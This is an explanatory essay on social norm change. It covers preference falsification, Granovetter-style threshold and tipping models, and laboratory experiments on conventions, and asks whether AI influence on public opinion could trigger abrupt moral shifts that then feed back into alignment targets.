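# Norm Tipping Points, Preference Falsification and Cascades: Could AI Trigger Abrupt Moral Change?

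## Norms, private attitudes and the claim about AI

A social norm is an unwritten rule about how members of a group ought to behave, sustained by their expectations of one another. Some norms concern customs such as tipping waiters, and others concern matters that people regard as moral, such as which insults are unforgivable and who may marry whom. *Modelling social norms* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez, 2024) notes that some norms, such as gender roles, change over generations, while others can change relatively quickly. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* (Andrighetto and Vriens, 2022) mentions changes including the turn against smoking in public places, the shift in many countries from norms against same-sex marriage to norms in favour of it, and the handshake suddenly becoming improper after the outbreak of COVID-19.

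Rapid norm changes look odd if a norm is simply the sum of what people believe, because most adults do not overhaul their convictions in a year or two. These changes look less odd if we distinguish between what people think, what they let others see, and what they suppose others think. Whether AI systems could trigger an abrupt change in public morality depends on the same distinctions.

### An office where everyone stays late

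Imagine an office of forty people in which nobody goes home before the head of department, who usually leaves at about seven. Thirty of them would rather leave at half past five and think the extra time achieves nothing, but none of the thirty has ever said so at work.

A *private attitude* is what a person thinks when no one else will find out. *Public expression* is what a person says or does where others can see it. A *perceived norm* is a person's belief about what most others do or approve of. Marta is one of the thirty. Her private attitude is that staying late is a waste of an evening. Her public expression is that she sits at her desk until seven and, when a new colleague asks about it, says you get used to it. Her perceived norm is that everyone stays and that most of them think it is right to stay. Everyone does stay, but only ten think it is right.

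Marta's mistake is a reasonable one. She can see forty people at their desks and cannot see what they think. Her colleagues can see her there too, so she is part of the evidence that misleads them. (Her conduct is a case of preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private one because of perceived social pressure. The error that she shares with her colleagues is pluralistic ignorance.)

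Gaps like this also occur outside invented offices. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), cites interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All of them said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because answering an interviewer is already a mild form of public expression, and some landlords may have wanted to seem broad-minded. Still, the landlords either misjudged one another or misreported their own attitudes, and in both cases the norm they perceived differed from the attitudes they stated.

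Perceived norms can also change when nobody's attitude has. People infer norms from limited evidence, such as what colleagues do, what a newspaper reports or what a government enacts. *Social norm change* (Andrighetto, Gavrilets and colleagues, 2024) describes two American experiments by Syropoulos and others. Participants who learned that their state had passed a mandate for 100% renewable energy came to believe that a larger percentage of the state's residents supported such a mandate.

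### Why people follow a norm they dislike

Bicchieri's account of norms puts these expectations at the centre. In the 2006 chapter she takes a behavioural rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P consists of people who know that R exists and applies to S, and who prefer to follow it on two conditions:

- *Empirical expectations*: the person believes that enough of the population follows R in situations of type S.
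- *Normative expectations*: the person believes that enough of the population expects her to follow R. For some people this will do. Others comply only if they also believe that those who expect it of them want them to comply, and may reward or punish them.

"Enough" has no fixed value. Each person has her own *threshold*, the share of others who must act before she will, and her conduct depends on whether she believes it has been reached. Bicchieri also distinguishes between whether a norm exists and whether people follow it. A norm exists as long as enough people *would* follow it if they had the right expectations, and they follow it when they have those expectations. So a norm that everybody has stopped following may still exist, in that a change in expectations could lead people to follow it again.

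The definition does not require that people like the rule. In a later statement of the theory, *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) describes a norm that all members of a group follow and believe the others endorse, although a majority dislikes it and does not think that anyone ought to follow it. Marta's office has a norm of this kind. When a person's own view of what is right conflicts with what she believes others think she should do, Bicchieri predicts that she will act on her belief about others. Bicchieri cites findings from social psychology that people's personal normative beliefs often fail to correlate with what they do, while their beliefs about what their group approves of correlate with it more reliably.

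People give way to such expectations for various reasons. One of Marta's colleagues fears a bad appraisal, and another wants to please the head of department. A third thinks the others are entitled to expect him to stay. He will probably stay even when the boss is on holiday, but the first two will not.

A small formula shows how much the perceived norm can do here. Gavrilets and colleagues restate an early model by the economist George Akerlof, in which a person gets the following utility from obeying a rule (x = 1) or breaking it (x = 0):

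u(x) = A₀π(x) − A₁(1 − x)y − A₂(1 − x)ȳ

Here π(x) is the material payoff, y is 1 if she believes in the rule and 0 if she does not, and ȳ is the share of people who support it. The weights A₀, A₁ and A₂ measure how much each term matters to her. Breaking the rule costs a believer some discomfort at acting against her own view, and it costs anyone a loss of reputation that grows with the number of supporters. Marta does not believe in the rule, so the middle term vanishes, and she stays late whenever A₂ȳ is larger than what the lost evening is worth to her. Suppose that the evening is worth 3 and A₂ is 10. Then she stays if more than 30% of the office supports the rule. The true figure is ten in forty, or 25%, and if she knew it she would go home. But she guesses thirty-six in forty, expects a loss of 9, and stays. (The numbers are invented, and Akerlof's ȳ is the true share, where this example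 uses her estimate of it.)

Bicchieri ranks the four possible outcomes for a burdensome rule that people would be better off without, using honour killing as her example. In Marta's office, the best outcome for her is that everybody leaves on time, and the second best is that everybody stays late. The third is that she alone stays late, which is a pointless sacrifice, and the worst is that she alone leaves on time. Marta does best by doing whatever the others do, so both "all stay" and "all leave" sustain themselves once people expect them. Game theorists call such a state an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it alone. Bicchieri adds that announcing the true figures might not shift the office from one to the other. Marta would have to trust the figures and believe that the others were really going to leave and that nobody would punish her for leaving.

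Bicchieri's account is a reconstruction of people's conduct, and she does not suppose that they consciously check these conditions. The direct evidence for it is thinner than its popularity suggests. Andrighetto and Vriens complain that researchers often bring in norms after the fact to explain what they observe, and that evidence of a norm *causing* behaviour is rare. In the better tests, researchers measure expectations separately from personal beliefs, then change the expectations, for example by describing an imagined situation in which most people do or do not approve, and look for a change in conduct. These studies are mostly short and done in laboratories with small groups. They provide fair evidence that expectations can drive behaviour, but they don't show how often expectations rather than convictions do so in a whole society.

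### Conventions, habits and moral convictions

Forty people could stay until seven for other reasons, and only some of those reasons produce a pattern that can collapse when expectations change.

Suppose the staff share one minibus and have agreed that it will leave at seven. Staying until seven is then a *convention*. Each person needs the lift, so she stays because she expects the others to stay, whether or not they think she *ought* to. If instead each of them stays because the roads are jammed until seven, staying is a *habit*, and she would do it even if everyone else went home. Bicchieri calls a group-wide pattern of this sort a "custom", according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her later book, *Norms in the Wild*. In ordinary speech the late evenings in Marta's office are a custom too, but in Bicchieri's terms they are a social norm. Someone who stays because she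 thinks she owes it to her clients has a *moral conviction*. She would stay even if the others left or thought her a fool.

Bicchieri's rough test is whether "everyone else was doing it" works as an excuse. It may excuse unpaid dues, but it does not excuse a soldier who has murdered prisoners.

If a moral norm is by definition one that people follow whatever others do, a change in expectations should not affect it, which makes it hard to see how moral norms could tip. The 2006 chapter's answer is that people's attitude towards a rule makes it social or moral. A rule about whom one may marry, or what one may say about a religion, can be an unconditional commitment for one person while her neighbour follows it only because others do. The Notre Dame review makes a similar point about handwashing, which some people in a town might do for their own health while others do it because it is expected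 of them. Bicchieri allows in a footnote that even commitments against killing have given way in communities where violence became normal.

A *public moral norm* is best understood as a rule with moral content that people in a group expect one another to follow, whether or not they hold it as a conviction. The share who do varies from norm to norm, and the larger it is, the fewer people would abandon the rule just because expectations changed.

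### What an alignment target is

An *alignment target* is the set of values, preferences or principles that developers train an AI system to follow. Training affects how a chatbot answers a question about euthanasia, for example, and which requests it refuses, even if nobody at the company deliberately chooses those behaviours. Developers can rely on their own judgement or draw on other people's. They can have raters compare answers and train the system towards the ones they prefer, or, more directly, ask samples of the public which principles it should follow. One reason to consult other people is legitimacy, since the staff of a single firm have no obvious mandate to settle moral disputes for millions of users. Another is that philosophers disagree too, so there is no accepted moral theory to use instead. But the answers come from a particular public at a particular time, and they may reflect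 private attitudes or only what people are willing to say, which makes the public's values hard to measure when opinion is changing.

### The claim in five steps

Researchers on norms have begun to ask what AI might do to them. Andrighetto and colleagues summarise an opinion piece by Baronchelli, which is mostly about how norms for the *use* of AI might form, but which also discusses how AI could influence future social norms in general and might worsen polarisation. A more specific worry joins that influence to the way developers choose alignment targets. It has five steps:

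1. Some moral norms stand close to a *tipping point*, the share of adopters beyond which a change spreads without further pushing.
2. AI can move private attitudes or perceived norms at scale. The candidates are chatbots that talk with people one at a time, algorithms that choose which posts they see, and software-run accounts that pass for people.
3. The movement becomes publicly visible and feeds on itself, as each person who changes gives others a reason to follow.
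4. The resulting change bypasses reflection: those who changed did not get there by weighing reasons, and would not endorse the new view if they did weigh them.
5. Developers then read their alignment targets off the changed public.

In the office example, an AI assistant might tell staff who ask about working hours that people in most offices now go home on time. A handful of employees start doing so. Others notice, and within a month most people leave by six and those who stay get odd looks. The firm then surveys the staff about what they value and adjusts the assistant to match, so it starts to treat late work as a fault. The same five steps could also lead to a new rule that everyone must stay until nine, since none of them depends on whether the old norm or the new one was better.

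The third step relies on Andrighetto and Vriens's point that early movers act on their own beliefs, while most of the people who follow after the tipping point do so because their expectations have changed. The followers' personal beliefs about what is right may not have changed. The early movers also need not be as numerous as they seem. Bicchieri, writing about fashion, remarks that the *perception* of a critical mass is often what tips behaviour, so a small but vocal minority may be enough. Fashions carry no moral "ought", so her remark may not extend to moral norms, but it explains why the second step mentions perceived norms alongside attitudes.

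The fourth step has to be about changes that people would not defend if asked, not just about people conforming without thinking. On Bicchieri's view, people conform without thinking most of the time, including to norms of fairness and reciprocity that many of them would defend.

Each of the five steps can fail separately. The norm may be nowhere near a tipping point. Chatbots may fail to persuade anyone, or they may persuade many people who never tell anyone, which would change private attitudes but not the public norm. If the norm does visibly shift, people may have thought carefully about the change. Developers may also base their targets on something other than current opinion. The full claim needs all five steps to hold, but parts of it would matter alone. If the first four held and developers ignored public opinion, AI would still have triggered an abrupt and unreflective moral change.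 Developers could also copy such a change from the public even if AI had played no part in causing it.

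## How individual thresholds produce sudden collective change

The claim about AI begins with norms that are close to a tipping point. How close a norm is depends on how people's thresholds vary, and the sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out the standard way to calculate it. His *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) considers choices between two options, such as striking or staying at work, where the costs and benefits of each option depend on how many others choose it. A person's threshold is how many others must act before the benefits of acting outweigh the costs for that person.

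Granovetter acknowledges in a footnote that he adapted the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose models of residential segregation in the early 1970s gave each resident a threshold for leaving a neighbourhood. Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, link the term "tipping point" to the "white flight" of the 1940s to 1970s, when white Americans left neighbourhoods once the share of Black residents passed some level. In these models, a city can end up segregated even though everyone would prefer mixed neighbourhoods. Granovetter left out location, so that each person responds to the whole group, but like Schelling he aimed to predict the outcome from individual thresholds.

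As with Marta's late evenings, a threshold describes what someone will do, which may differ from what she thinks is right. Granovetter gives the example of a group of delinquent boys. Most of them disapproved of breaking the law but had low thresholds for joining in, because they would have lost status by holding back.

### Two crowds of a hundred people

Granovetter imagines 100 people milling around in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

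If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the same person still breaks a window, but nobody else in the square will join a riot of one, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a troublemaker, but both descriptions would be wrong because the crowds differ by only one person's threshold.

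According to Macy and Evtushenko's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (2020), everyone joins if and only if, for every number L from 0 to 99, more than L people have a threshold of L or lower. The altered crowd fails this condition at L = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower.

### Where participation comes to rest

Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If 60% of a crowd is acting now, then in the next round everyone with a threshold of 60% or lower will be acting, and that share is F(60%). Writing r(t) for the share acting in round t, the rule is

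r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process rests where F(x) = x. Some resting points are stable and others are not. Take a population in which most thresholds lie towards the middle, so that F(x) = 3x² − 2x³. This curve satisfies F(x) = x at 0, at 50% and at 100%. If 40% are acting, the share falls to 35%, then 28%, then 20%, and eventually to nothing. If 60% are acting, it climbs to 65%, 72% and 80%, and eventually everyone acts. (Granovetter's basic model has no provision for rioters going home, so the downward path assumes that people can stop as well as start.)

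A group at 0 or 100% returns there after a small disturbance, but a group at 50% moves further away. This unstable resting point is the tipping point. The slope of F explains the difference. At 50% the slope is 1.5, so one extra percentage point of participants in this round produces 1.5 extra points in the next, and the disturbance grows. At 0 and 100% the slope is zero, so the disturbance dies out.

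Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, use the same curve to calculate how large a committed minority must be to carry everyone with it. If 10% of people act whatever others do, participation settles at 16.7%, and the tipping point drops from 50% to 33.3%. As the committed share grows, the two points move closer together until they meet at 25%, when the committed share is one ninth, or 11.1%. Beyond that, both disappear. A committed minority of 12% is therefore enough to carry the whole population, whereas without one, half the population would have to act before the change sustained itself. Discussions of tipping points easily confuse the size of the committed minority needed with the share of adopters at which the change takes off.

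Some people will never act, however many others do. Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, complain that under the usual assumptions the original model ends with either nobody or everybody acting. They divide the population into A people who certainly act, C who might, and a remainder who never will, which changes the rule to

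R(t + 1) = A + C · F(R(t))

where R is the number acting. This matters for moral norms that some people hold as convictions. Suppose that 10% always act, 30% never will, and the other 60% have thresholds that follow the curve above. Participation then rests at about 12.6%, and there is no tipping point at all. The slope of that curve never exceeds 1.5, so once more than a third of the population is immovable in one direction or the other, each newcomer brings in less than one more person and the change fizzles out. A public moral norm that many people hold as a conviction may simply have no tipping point.

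### A slightly wider spread of thresholds

In his best-known calculation, Granovetter gives the 100 people normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 25. He keeps the mean fixed and varies only the standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely the thresholds spread. Then F(x) = Φ((x − 25)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

With σ = 12.2, the people who act unprompted are those with thresholds of zero or below, and their share is Φ(−25/12.2) = Φ(−2.05), or about 2.0%. The next round's share is Φ((2.0 − 25)/12.2) = Φ(−1.88), or about 3.0%. Repeating the step for σ = 12.2 and σ = 12.3 gives the following percentages:

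| Round | σ = 12.2 | σ = 12.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| 30 | 5.4 | 10.5 |
| 33 | 5.4 | 19.5 |
| 36 | 5.4 | nearly 100 |
| At rest | 5.5 | nearly 100 |

When σ is 12.2, participation has a stable resting point at 5.5%, an unstable one just under 7%, and another stable one near 100%. The lower two merge at about 6.2% when σ reaches roughly 12.22, and they no longer exist at 12.3. Participation at 12.3 still rises slowly past that level, gaining little more than a tenth of a percentage point per round, so for twenty rounds an observer would see two similar crowds with a few people acting in each. Then participation in the 12.3 crowd jumps from a third to three quarters in a single round.

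Granovetter admits he has no obvious sociological explanation for why such a small difference matters so much. A few people wandering into the square could produce the extra spread. Anyone trying to explain the jump afterwards would want a cause proportionate to it, and would probably settle on whatever speech or scandal came just before.

### Why the way back differs from the way in

Once the crowd with the wider spread of thresholds has tipped, lowering the standard deviation from 12.3 back to 12.2 does not reverse the change, even if people can now stop as well as start. Full participation is stable at both values, and participation would have to fall below 7% before it kept falling by itself. If the standard deviation stays at 12.3, the mean threshold must rise from 25 to about 75 before full participation collapses. Between those two means, the same population with the same thresholds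 can be almost entirely active or almost entirely inactive, depending on its earlier level of participation.

This dependence on history is called *hysteresis*, a term physicists coined for magnetised iron. Because of it, removing what caused a norm to change does not necessarily reverse the change. A norm's survival is also weak evidence that people would choose it again, whether it is an old norm that has not yet been overturned or a new one that has just replaced it.

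Some social changes, including some rapid ones, occur without hysteresis. Krueger and colleagues compare eleven cases, including magnets, epidemics, lakes and segregated neighbourhoods, and conclude that abruptness and irreversibility often occur separately. Granovetter's model also allows for gradual change. When thresholds are spread widely enough, F(x) = x has only one solution, and participation rises or falls smoothly as conditions change.

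### Averages and luck

A group's average threshold is a poor guide to what the group will do. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1, meaning that each person will join as soon as one other person acts. Nobody acts, because nobody has a threshold of 0. The group with thresholds from 0 to 99 has a much higher average threshold, yet everyone in it acts. A researcher who surveyed only average willingness would wrongly expect the first group to be more likely to act.

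The outcome also depends on who happens to be in the crowd. Granovetter supposes that a city's thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 and that crowds of 100 form at random. By his calculation, just over half of these crowds produce at most one rioter, because they contain nobody with threshold 0, or one such person and nobody with threshold 1. Two cities with identical populations could therefore have very different histories. When Macy and Evtushenko drew random crowds of 100 from the normal distribution with σ = 12.2, nearly everyone joined in a quarter of the crowds, and the cascade failed in the rest.

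They then relaxed the assumption, shared by most earlier work, that people follow their thresholds exactly. In their version a person may act slightly too early or hold back slightly too long, with an average error rate of about 3%. Within 25 rounds every crowd had tipped, because someone eventually acted before reaching their threshold and filled the gap between other people's thresholds. In groups of ten the outcome remained a matter of luck, while groups of a thousand tipped faster than groups of a hundred. So the absence of a single person, which can stop a riot when people follow their thresholds exactly, matters much less in a large population of slightly erratic people. Such people can also start a change without an instigator.

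### Who can see whom

People don't give everyone's behavior equal weight. In one of Granovetter's examples, a man with a threshold of 50% is in a crowd of 100, 48 of whom have joined a riot. He would stay out if he weighted everyone equally, but he knows 20 of the people there, 15 of whom have joined, and he counts friends double. His weighted count is therefore 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, so he joins.

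A network's effect depends on what is spreading through it. A *simple contagion*, such as measles or news, can spread through a single contact, while in a *complex contagion* people need to see several others adopt before they do. Berry, Cameron and colleagues (2017), in *The Opacity Problem in Social Contagion*, say that social contagions often need several sources, especially when adoption requires sacrifice, is risky, stirs strong feelings, or becomes more worthwhile as others adopt. Openly rejecting a moral norm usually fits that description, since someone who does it alone may lose friends.

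A simple contagion spreads easily along the few ties between distant groups because one contact is enough to transmit it, but a complex contagion can stall there because it requires several. For example, everyone in two close-knit villages of equal size might have ten contacts and adopt a new norm once three of them have. If everyone in the first village has adopted the norm, and each person in the second knows nine fellow villagers and one person from the first, then each sees only one adopter among their ten contacts and does not adopt it. The norm stops spreading even though half of the combined population has adopted it.

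Close ties within a group help a new convention spread, because the early adopters are each other's friends and one person sees several of them at once. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) cites a 2010 result by the sociologist Damon Centola that complex contagions spread faster through clustered networks than through random ones. In the paper's own simulations, committed agents who moved around the network sharply lowered the tipping threshold, and in many set-ups they eventually converted everyone. That result depends partly on the design, since these agents never give up and nobody is equally committed to the old convention.

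Wiedermann and colleagues show that differences in people's thresholds can also come from the network. In their simulation, everyone who could be influenced acted once the same fixed share of their neighbours had acted. Measured as a share of the whole population, their thresholds still varied widely, because some people were closer to the early actors than others. Someone who looks cautious may therefore only be too far from the early actors to see what is happening.

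### Can the model explain anything at all?

After the fact, one can always attribute a sudden change to an unbroken chain of thresholds, and a failed protest to a gap in that chain. If nobody knew the thresholds beforehand, no outcome could have disproved either explanation. Krueger and colleagues note that critics already accuse researchers who study social tipping points of using the term too freely.

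Granovetter concedes that thresholds are hard to measure before people act. Researchers can rank people afterwards by when they joined and treat the number already acting as each person's threshold, but he calls this procedure tautological. It can also overestimate thresholds. If a woman puts her phone away while five friends take up a hashtag, and joins them when she next looks, the method would put her threshold at five, though one friend might have been enough. In one simulation by Berry and colleagues, everyone's threshold was 20% of their contacts, but the method recorded about a tenth of people as needing all their contacts to adopt first. The same team followed 50 hashtags among 3.2 million Twitter users, and for about two in five hashtags, the conclusion about peer influence depended on how they handled this problem. To partly correct it, they estimate thresholds from people who had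 not joined at one level of exposure but did when just one more contact had adopted. They then use personal characteristics to predict everyone else's thresholds.

Granovetter says the model would be useless if nearly all thresholds were 0 or 100%, because people would then not be responding to one another, as when everyone on a street opens an umbrella because it has started to rain. A stricter test is to estimate thresholds in one place and predict the outcome in another. David Dozier tried this in 1977 with records of when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. He used 18 villages to relate thresholds to the women's characteristics, then predicted outcomes in the other five. When those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, the model predicted far better than standard methods, and when they explained less, it did worse. Granovetter warns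 that some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the events they were supposed to predict, so this was only partly a forecast.

Evidence for tipping in neighbourhoods, the subject Schelling studied, is mixed. According to Krueger and colleagues, early studies found no universal tipping point, while later ones found a different point in each city, associated with racial attitudes. Data for 1970 to 2010 suggest that tipping came to depend less on those attitudes and more on whether people could find housing elsewhere, which is a different mechanism from Schelling's. Laboratory evidence is cleaner, and Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, writing for VoxEU, describe using a threshold model to predict which experimental groups would abandon a norm.

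A public moral norm is harder to test than any of these because people may hide the attitudes that their thresholds depend on. The economist Timur Kuran included this possibility in his version of the model. Granovetter also stresses that thresholds depend on the situation, so an estimate from one controversy may not hold in the next. Anyone who claims that a norm is close to tipping would need to estimate its thresholds in advance and use them to predict the share of adopters at which the change should take off.

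## What experiments show about tipping thresholds

To study how many activists it takes to overturn a norm, experimenters can vary their number in small groups who play for money, since nobody can rerun a real society with fewer of them. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues put 194 people from the web into ten online groups of 20 to 30. They let each group settle on a convention and then had a few planted players try to overturn it.

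### Renaming a face

Everyone in a group saw the same picture of a man or a woman. In each round, the software paired people at random, and both partners typed a name for the face. Each earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, then saw what the other had typed. Participants weren't asked to agree as a group and couldn't see all of the group's choices, but every group soon settled on one name.

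At that point the planted players, who were the committed minority, began typing a different name and kept typing it whatever their partners did. The other players could not identify them. The new name, such as Mary, had often won in earlier games, so it was no odder than the name it was meant to replace.

The ten groups formed five pairs. In each pair, the committed minority made up less than 25% of the players in one group and between 25% and 31% in the other. All five smaller minorities failed. A few ordinary players tried the new name but went back to the old one, and on average only 6% were using it at the end. All five larger minorities won over a majority. Minorities of 25 to 27% converted between 72% and 100% of the other players, and a minority of 31% converted everyone. In one pair, the minority that succeeded had only one more member than the one that failed.

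These results are good evidence that such a game has a tipping point, but they locate it less exactly than the famous figure of 25% suggests. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the tipping point could be anywhere in between.

### Where the 25% comes from

The exact figure comes more from a model of how people chose names than from the experiments. Each simulated player remembers the names its last M partners typed and picks the most common one. With M set to about 12, this rule predicted about 80% of the real players' choices. When Centola and colleagues ran the model with M = 12 and large populations, the smallest minority that could convert everyone was 24.2%.

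The method of resting points, which located the tipping point in Granovetter's crowds, gives the same answer. Let C be the committed share, and x the share of all players now typing the new name. Let P(x) be the chance that the new name fills more than half of an ordinary player's last twelve rounds, with a coin toss if it fills exactly six. Then the share in the next round is

x(t + 1) = C + (1 − C) · P(x(t))

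If C is 20%, the new name spreads to about 21% of the players and stops there. If C is 25%, it spreads slowly past 30% and then takes over. The stopping point disappears when C reaches 24.2%, with about 32% of all players using the new name. So roughly a quarter of the group must refuse to give in, but the change becomes self-sustaining only when about a third have adopted it.

A committed minority must be larger when players remember more rounds, because it wins converts when players happen to meet the new name unusually often. When 30% of players use the new name, a player still has about a 12% chance of meeting it in at least six of twelve rounds. Over a hundred rounds, this chance variation evens out. In the model, the minority must be a little over 10% of the group when players remember four rounds and 40% when they remember a hundred. In simulations for *Opinion response functions are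 key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024), it had to be about 31% when players remembered 25 rounds.

The threshold also depends on which convention people prefer. If simulated players like the new name twice as much as the old one, a committed minority of under 10% is enough. If they like the old name twice as much as the new one, the equation above gives a minority of about 43%. Centola and colleagues say that a bias towards the old convention requires only a marginally larger minority, which is fair for a slight bias but not for one this strong.

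The 2018 paper warns that 25% "is not expected to be a universal value for changing social conventions". Some retellings left out this warning. Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* said researchers had found that the share needed to reverse a majority viewpoint was "just 25 percent". *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering*, which reports a later network experiment, puts the figure from the same ten groups at about 20%.

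Estimates from elsewhere vary far more. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) gives a range from 3.5% to 40%, and *Multistability, intermittency, and hybrid transitions in social contagion models on hypergraphs* mentions evidence of linguistic changes in English and Spanish that needed only 0.3%. These estimates measure different quantities, such as the share of women in a company's leadership and the share of writers using a new word form.

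Much of the follow-up work since 2024 has changed the model rather than repeating the experiment with people. Shymanski and colleagues cite a 2024 literature survey by Gelfand and others, which found that tipping thresholds occur reliably but depend on how groups connect and how their members think. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) found that the minority needed to tip language models playing a naming game ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model. The 25% figure is best read as an approximate threshold for people who remember about twelve rounds and don't care which name wins.

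### When people come to want the change

Real campaigns usually start because some people have come to prefer an alternative. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, built this change in preferences into their game, without planting any confederates. They recruited 1,020 students in San Diego and divided them into 54 "societies", nearly all of 20 people. In each period, players met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every society settled on it. Then individual players' payoffs changed at random times so that they earned more from green, until everyone would have been better off if the whole society had switched.

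A player who failed to match her partner paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the society were choosing the other colour. The first people to choose green therefore paid the most. Let b be the benefit of choosing the colour one prefers, p the maximum penalty, and q the share of players choosing green. If the penalty is proportional to the share on the other side, a green player fails to match with probability 1 − q and then pays p(1 − q), so her expected loss is p(1 − q)². A blue player's expected loss is pq². Green is the better choice when

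b > p(1 − q)² − pq² = p(1 − 2q)

which rearranges to q > 0.5 − 0.5·b/p. The right-hand side is the tipping threshold, the share of green players at which someone who thinks only of her present payoff does better by joining them.

Suppose that the maximum penalty is 100 and the benefit is 14. The threshold is then 0.5 − 0.07, or 43%. Raising the benefit to 40 lowers it to 30%. Leaving the benefit at 14 and cutting the penalty to 26 lowers it to about 23%. (These amounts are illustrative, but the experiment used the same three thresholds and reached the lower two in these ways.)

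Somebody still has to go first, and a player may do so if she believes that her own defection will bring the change forward. If she expects to speed it up by γ rounds, her personal threshold is 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)·b/p, and she will go first if this falls to zero. In a society with a tipping threshold of 30%, that happens once γ reaches 1.5, whereas at 43% she must believe that she alone can speed up the change by more than six rounds. Given the researchers' estimate of how such beliefs vary, more than half of players who prefer green would be willing to go first in the 30% society, but only about 1% would in the 43% society, so a group of twenty there would usually have nobody willing to start.

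The model predicted that societies would nearly always change if the tipping threshold was below about 35% and hardly ever if it was above that. Five of six societies changed when the threshold was 23%, and all six changed at 30%. None of the six changed at 43%, although almost everyone in them preferred green by the end.

In a fourth set of six societies, the players chose the penalties themselves. They could have set low penalties, but the ones they chose put the average threshold at 40%, and only one society changed. The researchers explain in VoxEU that players who still preferred blue chose high penalties from the start. Players who preferred green would have gained from a new norm, but they then began to set high penalties too, because the half-finished transition was costing them money. Players were especially likely to raise penalties after a large loss of their own.

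The model was right about 23 of these 24 societies. That is impressive, but it was only partly a forecast, because the researchers estimated the distribution of γ from the same experiment. When they estimated it from half of the conditions and predicted the rest, the model still did well. The thresholds they set themselves were 23%, 30% and 43%, so the evidence that a boundary exists is stronger than the evidence that it lies at exactly 35%. The 35% is also not comparable to the 25% from the naming game, which is the size of a minority that never gives in, because Andreoni and colleagues' players could give up at any time, and many did.

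### Shared expectations and speed

The remaining conditions were designed to change what players expected of one another. They kept the threshold at 43%, where the baseline societies had all stayed with blue.

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Societies that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 0 of 6 |
| Faster feedback | Players saw one another's choices at once | 1 of 6 |
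| Smaller society | Each person made up a larger share of the group | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for leaders | A bonus for the four people who had chosen the winning colour longest | 3 of 6 |
| Public information | The instructions described what players in other societies had preferred in each period | 4 of 6 |
| Preference poll | In period 14, players could state which colour they preferred | 5 of 6 |

(In their later article for VoxEU, the researchers count ten changes out of twelve after public information or a poll, where the working paper's figures add up to nine.)

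With six societies in each condition, the differences between the poll and the public information, and between faster feedback and the baseline, mean little. The difference between the poll and faster feedback is more informative. Faster feedback let players see at once what everyone else was choosing, but for most of the game that was blue, the unpopular norm. Players with faster feedback made fewer attempts to start a change than those in the baseline, and Andreoni and colleagues suggest that would-be leaders learned sooner that nobody was following them.

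The poll worked even though it told players little about preferences that they didn't already know. They had all known from the start how and how fast preferences would shift, and by period 14 each could have worked out that a clear majority now preferred green. They stayed with blue because they didn't expect the others to switch that round, and the poll let them all revise that expectation at the same time. Bicchieri doubted that announcing the true figures would be enough to shift a norm like the one in Marta's office. In this game a poll usually was enough, but the players had no reason to distrust it, and the penalties for switching were small sums of money.

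The bonus for leaders produced a group of early movers in every society, but half of the societies still failed to tip because the bonus gave nothing to the slightly more cautious people who had to move next. Early movers tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity. Even where the change succeeded, most of them earned less than they would have if everyone had stayed with blue throughout.

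### Partisan buttons

Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, tested options that, unlike blue and green, meant something to players outside the laboratory. They ran their games online in the weeks around the 2020 American presidential election, with 805 people in 68 groups. Each group started with twelve members, all Democrats or all Republicans, though players did not know this. Partners earned 200 points for making the same choice and 50 for making different ones.

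Once a group had a norm, the researchers changed the payoffs for a randomly chosen half of its members. These members would now earn 350 points for choosing the other option, whatever their partners did. The rest kept the old payoffs, so they would gain by switching if enough of the others did. Nobody would earn less if the whole group switched.

In some groups, the two buttons showed the symbols @ and #. In the others, one button showed a triumphant Biden and the other a triumphant Trump. The monetary payoffs were the same in both cases.

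The groups with neutral symbols tipped. By the end, about 85% of players were choosing the new option, including roughly three quarters of those whose own payoffs had not changed. With the partisan images, every Democratic group had settled on Biden and every Republican group on Trump, and these groups did not tip after the payoffs changed. About two thirds of the players with new incentives switched, but only around a fifth of the others did. This put the new option at about 44%, less than the share of players who had been given an incentive to choose it. The groups stayed split between the two options, and partners often lost payoffs by failing to match.

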